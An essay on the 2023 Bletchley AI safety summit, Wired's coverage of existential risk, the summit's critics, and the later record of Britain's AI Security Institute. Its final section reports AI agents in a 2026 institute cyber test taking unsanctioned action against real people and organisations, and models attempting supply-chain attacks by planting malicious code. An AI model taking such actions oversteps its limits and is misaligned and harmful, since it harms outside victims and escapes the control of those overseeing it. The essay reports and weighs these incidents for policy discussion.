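Rishi Sunak's government held the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when people were arguing fiercely about existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Wired's own position in the argument is hard to identify because a magazine prints many opinions that aren't its own.

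The views in an interview are the interviewee's, and printing them shows only that the editors expected readers to be interested. Headlines are closer to the magazine's own voice, but an editor usually writes them, in a few words and partly to attract readers, so they can be blunter than the article. The choice of sources is better evidence of the magazine's stance over many articles than in one. The Reuters Institute's count of British coverage in 2018 is evidence of this kind, but it measured how often journalists cited industry, not how often they cited people worried about extinction.

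The best evidence of a publication's position is a statement by its editor. Wired's editors made at least two such statements: Rowan's "unreconstructed optimists" letter of 2009 and Lichfield's 2022 essay, which criticised both optimists and pessimists. Both were about technology in general, so they are weak evidence of Wired's position on existential risk.

### What Stephen Hawking told Wired

In 2017 the physicist Stephen Hawking told Wired that the genie was out of the bottle and that he feared "AI may replace humans altogether". He reasoned that since people already design computer viruses, someone would design an AI that improves and copies itself, and that it would be a new form of life that outperforms humans.

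Other outlets made his remark stronger as they repeated it. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, a short article for Fortune, opened by saying Hawking thought robots would one day "actually replace humanity completely". This changed Hawking's "may" to "will" and AI to robots. Galeon, in *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity*, quoted the remark correctly for the technology site Futurism but added that Hawking expected AI to become superintelligent "soon". Galeon later acknowledged in the same article that Hawking hadn't really given a timetable. The World Economic Forum then republished the article, with a note that the views were the author's alone.

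Neither Wired's editors nor the Forum had endorsed the warning. Hawking had been making it for some time, as both Price and Galeon pointed out, and in March 2017 he had told The Times that controlling AI might take "some form of world government". He also told Wired that humanity needed to find a second planet to live on, which nobody treats as the magazine's position. The interview would be evidence of a stance if the editors had argued for Hawking's view under their own names, or if their reporters had regularly consulted people who shared it.

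### What the governments agreed

The summit was held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War. The government limited it to frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days before the summit, listed the risks for discussion as misuse, loss of control and societal harms. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, British officials justified the narrow scope by pointing to existing international talks, which mostly dealt with other aspects of AI or included only advanced economies. China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria attended the summit, though none belonged to the main groups holding those talks.

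The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that AI poses short-term and longer-term risks, that the makers of powerful systems are responsible for their safety, and that governments should work together on the dangers. They did not try to agree on enforceable rules.

Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models for safety tests. In *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that this was "light on details". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain "early or priority access" in June, and Sunak didn't explain what was new. He also didn't say whether governments would receive a model's weights (the numbers set during training) or only be able to send it questions. He turned a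 temporary taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to do the testing. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international report on what scientists knew about the risks.

### The "Doom-Obsessed Mess"

In October 2023, before the summit, Wired ran a headline calling it a "Doom-Obsessed Mess". ITPro Today (2023) also mentioned doom in its headline, which ended "Doom Is on the Agenda", but it was describing what the delegates would discuss rather than passing judgement as Wired had.

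That judgement was about the summit rather than the risk. An editor could have approved those words whether they thought extinction was a serious possibility that Sunak's advisers had handled badly or thought it was nonsense. Wired's newsrooms had also merged by then, so the headline on its own can't be credited to London. Wired probably ran Hawking's fear in 2017 and the complaints about Sunak's summit in 2023 because both were good stories, not because its policy had gone from dread to mockery.

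Plenty of people shared the complaint. Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the case more than a month before the summit. McBride (2023), in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful*, gave three reasons to expect no lasting international commitments:

- The agenda reflected a preoccupation with existential risk, which McBride traced to the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, on Sunak and his advisers. McBride accepted that new models could help people do harm but thought the idea that AI would soon end the world "not grounded in reality".
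- Britain was ignoring bodies that already worked on global rules, such as the Global Partnership on AI. Those bodies had achieved little, partly because states wanted AI for their own strategic advantage, and McBride saw no reason why a new forum would do better.
- Britain was a minor player. Nearly all the companies and states able to build such models were American or Chinese, and the White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from the leading firms.

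The day after the summit ended, the website ConservativeHome carried a similar attack from the right. *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism* (Kuszynski, 2023) said that the organisers had abandoned real-world concerns for stories about an AI apocalypse. Critics from civil society were more concerned about who was setting the agenda. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that industry had completely captured the conversation. According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations in London that week met at the British Library because they weren't on the guest list at Bletchley. In a speech at the American embassy, Vice President Kamala Harris asked about an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?"

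Some of this criticism was truer of the plans for the summit than of the summit itself. McBride wrote in September that the agenda covered only misuse and loss of control, but by 27 October the government had added societal harms. Kak welcomed the late change. At the summit, delegates judged that the AI systems of the time were "relatively easily controlled" and did not present an existential risk. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the science minister, had told technology executives at DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's benefits, which does not suggest an obsession with doom.

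Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and wrote afterwards that "doomer-ism" dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he defended the summit mainly on the grounds that the alternative was nothing. The pioneers of the internet never held such a conversation about security, and Martin thought people were still suffering cyberattacks and other online harms as a result. He conceded that the declaration and the testing agreement were thin. But he said Bletchley was more a conference than a summit, and that it had produced a group of officials and experts who would meet again in South Korea and France.

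Martin's defence works against McBride's prediction that the meeting would be pointless, but less well against the charge that its organisers had their priorities wrong, which he partly accepted. He wrote that governments had sincerely but wrongly warned of a "Cyber 9/11" a decade or two earlier, and that effort had gone into a threat that hardly existed while criminals and spies exploited ordinary software flaws. He worried that exaggerating the danger of extinction could have the same effect.

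Others rejected the choice between the two kinds of risk. *Nature* had published an editorial in June 2023 urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public should assess risks, was partly a reply to it. The paper argues that even a modest probability of disaster deserves attention if the disaster would be large enough. That is a good reason not to dismiss the subject, but it doesn't settle how much of a government's limited time the subject should get.

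### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

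People who read the existential headlines mostly did not become less worried about present harms, as they should have if talk of extinction distracts people. In the first experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but also as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. Across the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

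The one contrary result came from the second experiment, in which the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and the other experiments had no British participants, so it would be worth repeating in Britain alone.

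This is fairly reassuring for a magazine, because the experiments tested the effect of showing people headlines, which is roughly what a magazine does. But they tested each person only once, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They also provide little evidence about Martin's worry, which concerned how governments divide their effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction of individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

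A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee did not rule out a catastrophe. Its list of near-term risks included cyberattacks and child abuse material, and the institute that Sunak founded now works on both.

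### The institute three years later

The institute, now the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after release. They check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it behaves as its developers intend. Adam Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025.

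McBride's first objection, about the preoccupation with existential risk, fits this record only in part. The AI Security Institute's list of its work to October 2026 includes studies of fraud, AI-generated child abuse material, chatbots that misinform voters, and how much AI raises productivity at work. Cyberattacks and the conduct of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, take up far more of the 2026 list. None of the titles mentions bias or discrimination, the harms that Harris's example and the West Midlands policing model raised. This is a gap in the institute's work, but other bodies, including the data protection regulator, deal with such cases. To prove that the institute has been a distraction, a critic would have to show that those bodies lost money or attention because the institute gained it.

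Loss of control has also become less hypothetical. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Its staff later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. They found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. None of this comes close to extinction, and the institute's own test had let the agents reach real people. But in 2023 the delegates had thought such systems easy to control, and Kuszynski had called the whole subject science fiction.

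McBride was too pessimistic about international cooperation. The institute belongs to a network founded in 2024, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute (2026). However, the guidance isn't binding, and China, which signed the declaration, isn't a member.

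McBride's point about Britain's dependence on America has held up best. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Trump administration soon gave way, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share anything.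 Perrigo had noticed how little the companies had promised on the day of the announcement.

At the end of November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work well enough on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An institute set up to study these dangers has some interest in having them seen as important, but its staff have tested more of the systems than almost anyone outside the companies. Their advice makes it much harder to treat loss of control as a distraction than it was when Wired ran its headline.

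Burnham read out part of the letter to a parliamentary committee and told it that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One attack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had helped. In 2023 Martin had listed larger cyberattacks among the dangers still "coming down the track".
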